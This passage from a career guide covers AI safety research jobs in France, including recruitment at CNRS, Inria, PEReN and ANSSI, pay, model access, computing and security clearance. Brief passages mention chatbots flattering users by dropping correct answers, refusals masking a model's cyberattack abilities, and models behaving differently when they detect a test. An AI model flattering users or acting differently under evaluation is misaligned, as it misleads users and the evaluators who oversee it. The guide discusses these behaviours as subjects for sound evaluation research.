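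The million euros is a research budget, so candidates should ask separately about their own salary. A doctoral student paid 2,300 euros a month would cost about 116,000 euros over three years, assuming employer contributions of 40%. The budget could therefore pay for a small team, but computing might take a large share. The notice promises a clear pathway to permanent posts in France. Candidates should ask whether that means a reserved post with a review or a better chance in the usual competitions.

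Inria's visiting chairs are for researchers who already have a permanent post abroad, and they are a good way to try out a collaboration before deciding whether to move. Under the 2026 call, researchers 5 to 12 years past their doctorate could spend six to nine months in France over three years, while more experienced researchers could spend 10 to 12 months over five years. Inria pays them a salary while they are there. For the 2027 programme, Inria (2026) asked its centres to forward applications by 15 October 2026, so new candidates will have to wait for the next call.

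### Posts at LNE, PEReN and ANSSI

LNE, PEReN and ANSSI recruit mainly through individual job notices. LNE generally offers contracts similar to those in the private sector. PEReN and ANSSI take both civil servants and contract staff, often for data science, software or security jobs. Candidates usually apply with a CV and covering letter, then have interviews with the future manager and sometimes take a technical test. A doctorate is useful for some posts but rarely essential. French matters more than in most research teams because the staff write for companies, ministries and regulators. Applicants to ANSSI should check the nationality and security conditions in each notice.

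### A year's plan for a foreign postdoc

This plan starts in April and leads to the following year's competitions. It also works for someone who is still abroad.

| Month | What to do |
|---|---|
| April | Choose one or two CNRS sections. Look up recent recruits and read their research pages. |
| May | Write to four or five team leaders with a short project idea and one relevant paper. |
| June | Offer a seminar and ask about joint projects, likely posts and the laboratory's internal deadlines. |
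| July | Choose two or three host teams. Order the certified translation of the doctoral certificate. |
| August | Write the pages on past research, with the best results first. |
| September | Draft the project and discuss it with each host team. |
| October | Ask someone outside the field to read it, and contact referees. |
| November | Adapt the project to each laboratory and finish the application. |
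| December | Check the official posts and dates, register with CNRS and look for Inria's call. |
| January | Submit to CNRS several days early, then prepare the Inria application. |
| February | Follow the shortlists and practise a ten-minute talk. |
| March to May | Attend interviews and continue applying for other jobs. |
| June and July | Wait for the final juries and discuss start dates. |

Applicants to the 2027 CNRS competition have only a few weeks to carry out this plan. That is realistic for a postdoc who already knows a French team and has a draft project. Others can write to two or three team leaders immediately, but may do better to aim for Inria's later deadline or the following year.

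### Common mistakes

Some candidates contact a host team only after finishing the application, when it is hard to turn a general proposal into a project that uses the team's expertise. Candidates who get in touch earlier can also learn whether the team has a desk for them, is interested, or has a stronger local candidate for the same competition.

Some candidates write a project that fits no section. A proposal about AI policy, for example, may have too little computer science for section 2 and too little about language or autonomous systems for section 3. To check the fit, a candidate can ask a recent recruit to read only the title and first page and name the section. If the recruit can't tell, the project needs a sharper scientific question or belongs in the social sciences.

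Some candidates are also unprepared for the winter deadline, which falls just after the holidays, when translators, referees and laboratory administrators may be away. Candidates should collect every document by mid-December and convert the deadline from Paris time to their own.

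## Strengths and constraints of the career

A permanent post in a French public institute offers job security and wide freedom to choose what to study, but it pays much less than AI companies or the British government. Safety researchers also face limits that matter less in other subjects, because they often need access to companies' models, a lot of computing power and the State's trust.

### Job security and choice of subject

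Permanent researchers work for their institute rather than for a team or a grant. Hcéres, the national research evaluation body, reports in its *Rapport d'évaluation d'Inria* (2024) that Inria sets up its project-teams for four years at a time. If a team closes, its permanent researchers keep their jobs and join another team. They can therefore spend several years on one question, such as why a test score fails to predict how a model behaves in everyday use. They are also well placed to publish unwelcome results, because they have no fixed-term contract that the institute could decline to renew.

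In practice, funding limits researchers' freedom to choose their subjects. A permanent post comes with a salary, but usually without money for doctoral students, engineers or paid access to commercial models. Researchers apply for that money separately, and the calls for projects influence what they study. They have the most freedom when one or two people can do the work cheaply.

Fixed-term staff have much less protection than permanent staff. An engineer may spend two years building a test platform, then leave when the grant ends, just as other teams start to use it. Candidates can ask who maintained the team's last piece of software after its author left.

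### Pay

The table compares pay at the entry grade for permanent researchers with pay at two employers that compete for the same people. The foreign figures come from job notices published in 2025 and exclude pensions and company shares. The conversions use rates of 1.15 euros to the pound and 1.15 dollars to the euro.

| Post | Gross annual pay | In euros |
|---|---|---:|
| CRCN, on the 2026 scale | 33,096 to 54,126 euros | 33,000 to 54,000 |
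| Technical staff, UK AI Security Institute | 65,000 to 145,000 pounds | 75,000 to 167,000 |
| Interpretability researcher, Anthropic, San Francisco | 315,000 to 560,000 dollars | 274,000 to 487,000 |

The British institute's lowest salary is more than twice the lowest CRCN salary. Over five years, the gap adds up to about 208,000 euros before tax. Anthropic's lowest salary is about five times the top of the CRCN scale, although living in San Francisco is expensive and the job is less secure.

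French researchers get long holidays, and their pay scale is almost the same across the country, so a salary that is tight in Paris goes further in Rennes or Grenoble. CNRS and Inria also recruit researchers of any nationality, while the British civil service excludes many foreign candidates. These advantages make the pay easier to accept, but they do not close the pay gap. A monthly budget would help anyone with debts or a family to support decide whether to spend a winter on applications.

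### Independence from AI companies

Public researchers do not earn more when a model passes a test, and they hold no shares in the company that made it. A company's own safety team may be just as honest, but its employer decides whether to publish the results and loses money if a launch is late. Regulators and courts therefore have good reason to want an evaluation from public researchers as well.

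Public institutes have other interests, though. According to Hcéres, Inria redirected its industrial partnerships towards French companies and creating start-ups between 2018 and 2022. The State also wants French AI companies to succeed. An evaluator who finds a serious fault in a French model may therefore meet more resistance than if the model were American. Publishing the test method before running the test makes it harder for anyone to adjust the criteria to suit the result.

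### Influence on policy

French public researchers can reach ministers quite directly. In February 2026 Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, asked the government's AI advisory council, CIANum, to set up a commission on generative AI and people's vulnerabilities. Serena Villata, a CNRS research director, chaired it with two psychiatrists, Raphaël Gaillard and Amine Benyamina. The nine-member commission held 55 hearings and delivered its report to President Macron on 10 November.

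In the CNRS interview *IA : tous vulnérables*, Villata says that her research has always had links with law. She leads a team at Sophia Antipolis that uses AI to analyse political speech, online hate and propaganda. This work led to a seat on a pilot digital ethics committee in 2019, then places on CIANum and the permanent ethics committee in 2025. The interview is one of the few recent first-hand accounts of such a career, and it comes from someone for whom staying in public research worked well.

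The commission made 18 recommendations. The most important one for evaluators would require companies to have consumer generative AI assessed before releasing it. Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026) describes this as a multidisciplinary risk evaluation. Le Fil IA's *Pour rester en France, ChatGPT et Gemini pourraient devoir passer un examen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a press article, adds that the requirement is modelled on the approval of medicines. Systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini would also need a satisfactory evaluation to stay on the market, but professional tools would be exempt.

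Part of this evaluation would be fairly easy to design. To measure flattery, for example, a tester could ask a chatbot hundreds of factual questions twice, once neutrally and once after confidently stating a wrong answer, and count how often it abandons a correct answer. Emotional dependence is much harder to measure, because researchers would have to follow real users for months and compare them with similar people who use the chatbot less. That is why the commission wants several disciplines involved, and why such a law would create work for psychologists as well as computer scientists.

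Because professional tools are exempt, an AI agent that companies use to write software could escape the evaluation, even if it were very good at cyberattacks. The commission was mainly concerned with harm to users and to democratic life, including weaker critical thinking, emotional attachment and disinformation. France would probably also need the European Union's agreement, because the AI Act limits the extra conditions that a member state can place on selling AI systems. Supporters can reply that European rules often begin as national proposals.

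The case also shows how evidence can lose detail when it is used in policy. *Protéger sans empêcher*, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's web page presenting the report, cites MIT researchers for the claim that writing with chatbots would reduce "cognitive amplitude" by 55%. The figure seems to come from a 2025 experiment that measured connections between brain regions while 54 people wrote essays. Weaker connections during one task do not mean that people lost half their ability to think. A researcher on such a commission can do a lot of good by correcting claims like this before publication.

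Two days after the report's delivery, Le Fil IA noted that the government had not announced any decision on it. The commission was about six months late. Researchers who take on this kind of work can therefore spend most of a year on recommendations that may never become law. They should agree beforehand with their team and institute on how much other work to put aside.

This influence depends on good French. A researcher can publish, supervise students and take part in international tests in English, but hearings, drafting and late changes to a text are mostly in French. Someone who arrives without French can start by giving technical advice alongside a French-speaking colleague, and take lessons early.

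### Access to advanced models

Most teams can test a commercial model by paying for access and sending it questions. This is enough to measure many kinds of error, but it leaves two important gaps.

First, a model's refusals can hide its abilities. If it refuses to help with a cyberattack, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or is following its safety training. Testing a version without the usual safeguards would settle the question, but companies give such versions to very few outsiders. Second, researchers who want to know why a model behaves as it does often need its weights, the numbers it learned in training. With the weights, they can record the model's internal activity as it answers, change part of that activity and see whether the answer changes.

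French evaluators have had reason to worry about access to AI models. When Anthropic first provided Mythos, nearly all the organisations that received it were American. CIANum's *AI and Cybersecurity* warns that this raises an acute question about French and European capacity to evaluate such models. Access has since improved a little, as organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. The British institute still has a clear advantage because it has tested some companies' models before release since 2024.

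Researchers can avoid part of the problem by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. These models are good for developing methods, and other teams can repeat the experiments. They are less useful for finding out what the most advanced closed models can do, or for warning the public before a launch.

Governments may also get better access. The AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model and to appoint independent experts to evaluate it. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, published on 9 November 2026, policymakers, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. The CIANum commission wants accredited researchers to see data on how companies train their models and make money from them, and on how people use them. Any of these could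 help a French team, but a candidate starting next year would do better to plan around the access the team has now.

### Computing power

Public researchers have free use of Jean Zay, a supercomputer that CNRS runs near Paris. Since its expansion in 2025, it has had 1,456 Nvidia H100 processors, a type that companies use to train and run large models. GENCI, the public company responsible for France's national supercomputers, allocates computing time to research whose results will be public.

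There are two main ways to apply:

- **Dynamic access** is for smaller projects, up to 50,000 standard processor hours. Teams can apply at any time of year and usually get a quick answer.
- **Regular access** is for larger projects. GENCI holds two calls a year, and scientific committees review the applications.

A dynamic allocation gives an academic evaluation project a generous amount of computing time. An hour on an H100 counts as four standard hours, so the allocation provides up to 12,500 H100 hours. That is enough to run eight H100s continuously for 65 days. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a team could keep two copies running on four H100s each and put thousands of test questions to them.

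Training a leading model is far beyond the capacity of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Meta reported using 30.8 million H100 GPU hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in 2024. Jean Zay's H100s could provide about 12.8 million hours a year if they did nothing else, so the same training would take almost two and a half years. Companies have since built much larger machines. Public teams cannot easily study how dangerous abilities appear during the training of the biggest models unless a company shares intermediate versions.

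The national audit office's report *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (Cour des comptes, 2025) counts the growth in public computing among the strategy's successes, but calls for a change of approach to increase capacity further. In the meantime, evaluators can do a lot with small experiments, carefully chosen questions and open models. A candidate whose project needs thousands of processors for months would do better with a company partner or another employer.

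### Security approval and limits on publishing

Some French laboratories are in restricted zones, known as ZRRs. The law protects these zones because their research could help a foreign power, a weapons programme or terrorists. Anyone who wants to work in one, including French citizens, needs the institution's permission, which depends on a favourable opinion from the ministry.

The process usually takes these steps:

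1. The team chooses a candidate and collects an identity document, a CV and a description of the project and its funding.
2. The institution sends the file to the ministry's security service, which can take about two months to reply.
3. The institution grants or refuses access. Inria's standard job notice warns that an unfavourable opinion cancels the appointment.

The ministry rarely explains a refusal in detail. Applicants who have worked at an institution with military links, or whose funding comes from a foreign government, should expect closer attention. Passing the competition does not replace the ministry's approval, so CNRS candidates should ask about each laboratory they name. Foreign applicants should wait for written approval before resigning from a job, ending a lease or paying for a move. The check can also apply to visitors and to remote access to a laboratory's computers, which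 may complicate work with colleagues abroad.

Once hired, researchers can choose how to publish most of their work. As public employees, they must keep professional secrets and not reveal confidential information from their job. They should also show some restraint in public statements about their employer, although the law gives researchers wide freedom to speak about their own subject. Contracts add further limits. A company that provides an unreleased model may ask to read the paper before publication, and an agency may keep details of an attack secret until the flaw is fixed.

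A short delay before an evaluator publishes a working attack is sensible, because immediate publication could put users in danger. Problems start when a partner can delay the paper indefinitely or remove an embarrassing result that poses no security risk. A good agreement names the person who decides, sets a deadline and limits what that person can remove. People at PEReN and ANSSI can expect more confidential work than academic researchers, because their results often feed into an investigation or a security operation.

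### Side work and moves to companies

Civil servants must in principle devote their working time to their public job, but researchers have more freedom than most to do other work. They can write books freely, and teach or consult for a company if their employer agrees. They can also help start a company based on their research. Gaël Varoquaux, for example, remained a research director at Inria while co-founding Probabl, a company built around the machine-learning software scikit-learn.

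Permanent researchers can also take unpaid leave to work for a company, for up to ten years over a career, and then ask to return, which makes trying industry less risky. Many people leave before getting a permanent post. Arthur Mensch did a doctorate in an Inria team, joined Google DeepMind and then co-founded the French AI company Mistral. That route gave Mensch far more computing power than a public laboratory could offer, along with the pressures of a business.

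Evaluators need to be especially careful about conflicts of interest. French criminal law prohibits public employees from joining a company for three years after they personally supervised it, signed contracts with it or advised the authorities about it. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of 200,000 euros. Publishing a paper on a company's model would not normally trigger the ban, but auditing the company for a regulator could. Anyone who hopes to work for an AI company later should keep a list of their official assignments and consult the institute's ethics officer before accepting an offer.

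### What two audits found about money and management

Hcéres evaluated Inria for the period from 2018 to 2022. Nine experts from four countries started from a self-assessment that Inria delivered in May 2023 and published their conclusions in March 2024. At the end of 2022, 4,742 people contributed to Inria's work, and partner institutions employed 1,937 of them, or about 41%. Inria spent 260 million euros that year across all of digital science.

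The experts praised the quality of Inria's results and the scale of its reforms, but found many of the reforms unfinished. They warned against ambitions growing faster than resources and asked the State to commit funding for several years. Hcéres also recommended a clear financial framework for Inria's support to public policy. This matters for AI evaluators because work for regulators can take time away from research if nobody pays for extra staff. The experts also asked for more stable and understandable management and a bigger role for staff in preparing the next contract with the State.

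Auditors from the Cour des comptes examined the national AI strategy, investigating about 20 organisations and interviewing around 50 people between March and May 2025, then holding hearings in September. They found that the State had planned 1.1 billion euros for 2023 to 2025, a third less than first announced, and that only 35% of the money had been used by 30 June 2025. They blamed slow starts in most of the schemes and also found the strategy's management too complicated.

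The Cour des comptes found significant progress on trustworthy AI and counted more than 4,000 AI researchers in France. It also reports that France rose from 13th to fifth in the Global AI Index in a year, and to third for research and training. The index measures a country's general strength in AI, so it gives little information about the quality of safety work.

Hcéres and the Cour both let the organisations they examine respond. Inria's chief executive added four pages of observations to the Hcéres report, and the Cour prints the replies to its findings in an annex. Candidates can read these replies to see which criticisms the managers accept.

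Since the audits, Inria has signed a new contract with the State that runs until 2028, which partly answers the request for a longer-term view. AI evaluation also has its own programme now, but its 13.5 million euros is small compared with the budget of about 66 million pounds a year that the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025. The French programme funds research rather than a whole institute, but the gap in funding helps explain why the UK institute can hire more evaluators and pay them more.

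The outlook for permanent posts is less clear. A 2020 research law planned higher spending until 2030, but Parliament votes on the money every year. France will elect a new president in April 2027, and the France 2030 investment plan is nearing the end of its original five years. Existing grants should continue, but new ones may come late or have different priorities. Candidates for 2027 may want to ask whether a project has received its money.

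### Signs that a post is going badly

Every research job has slow months, but some problems are worth acting on before they use up a whole contract:

- After six months, the team still has no access to the models it planned to study, and nobody has set a date.
- No colleague works on evaluation, so nobody can spot a weak test or explain why two scores disagree.
- The subject changes with each funding programme, and the team drops its tests before anyone has used the results.
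- The team measures what is easy to score and keeps postponing harder questions, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test.
- Meetings and reports for ministries take up most of the week, while promotion still depends on publications.
- A partner has held back a paper for months without naming a security risk.

A team leader can often solve one of these problems with a new collaborator or a clearer agreement. If several last a year, a permanent researcher can ask to move to another team without leaving the institute. People on fixed-term contracts have less time, so it helps to finish a paper, dataset or tool to show other employers, and to start looking for a job at least six months before the contract ends.
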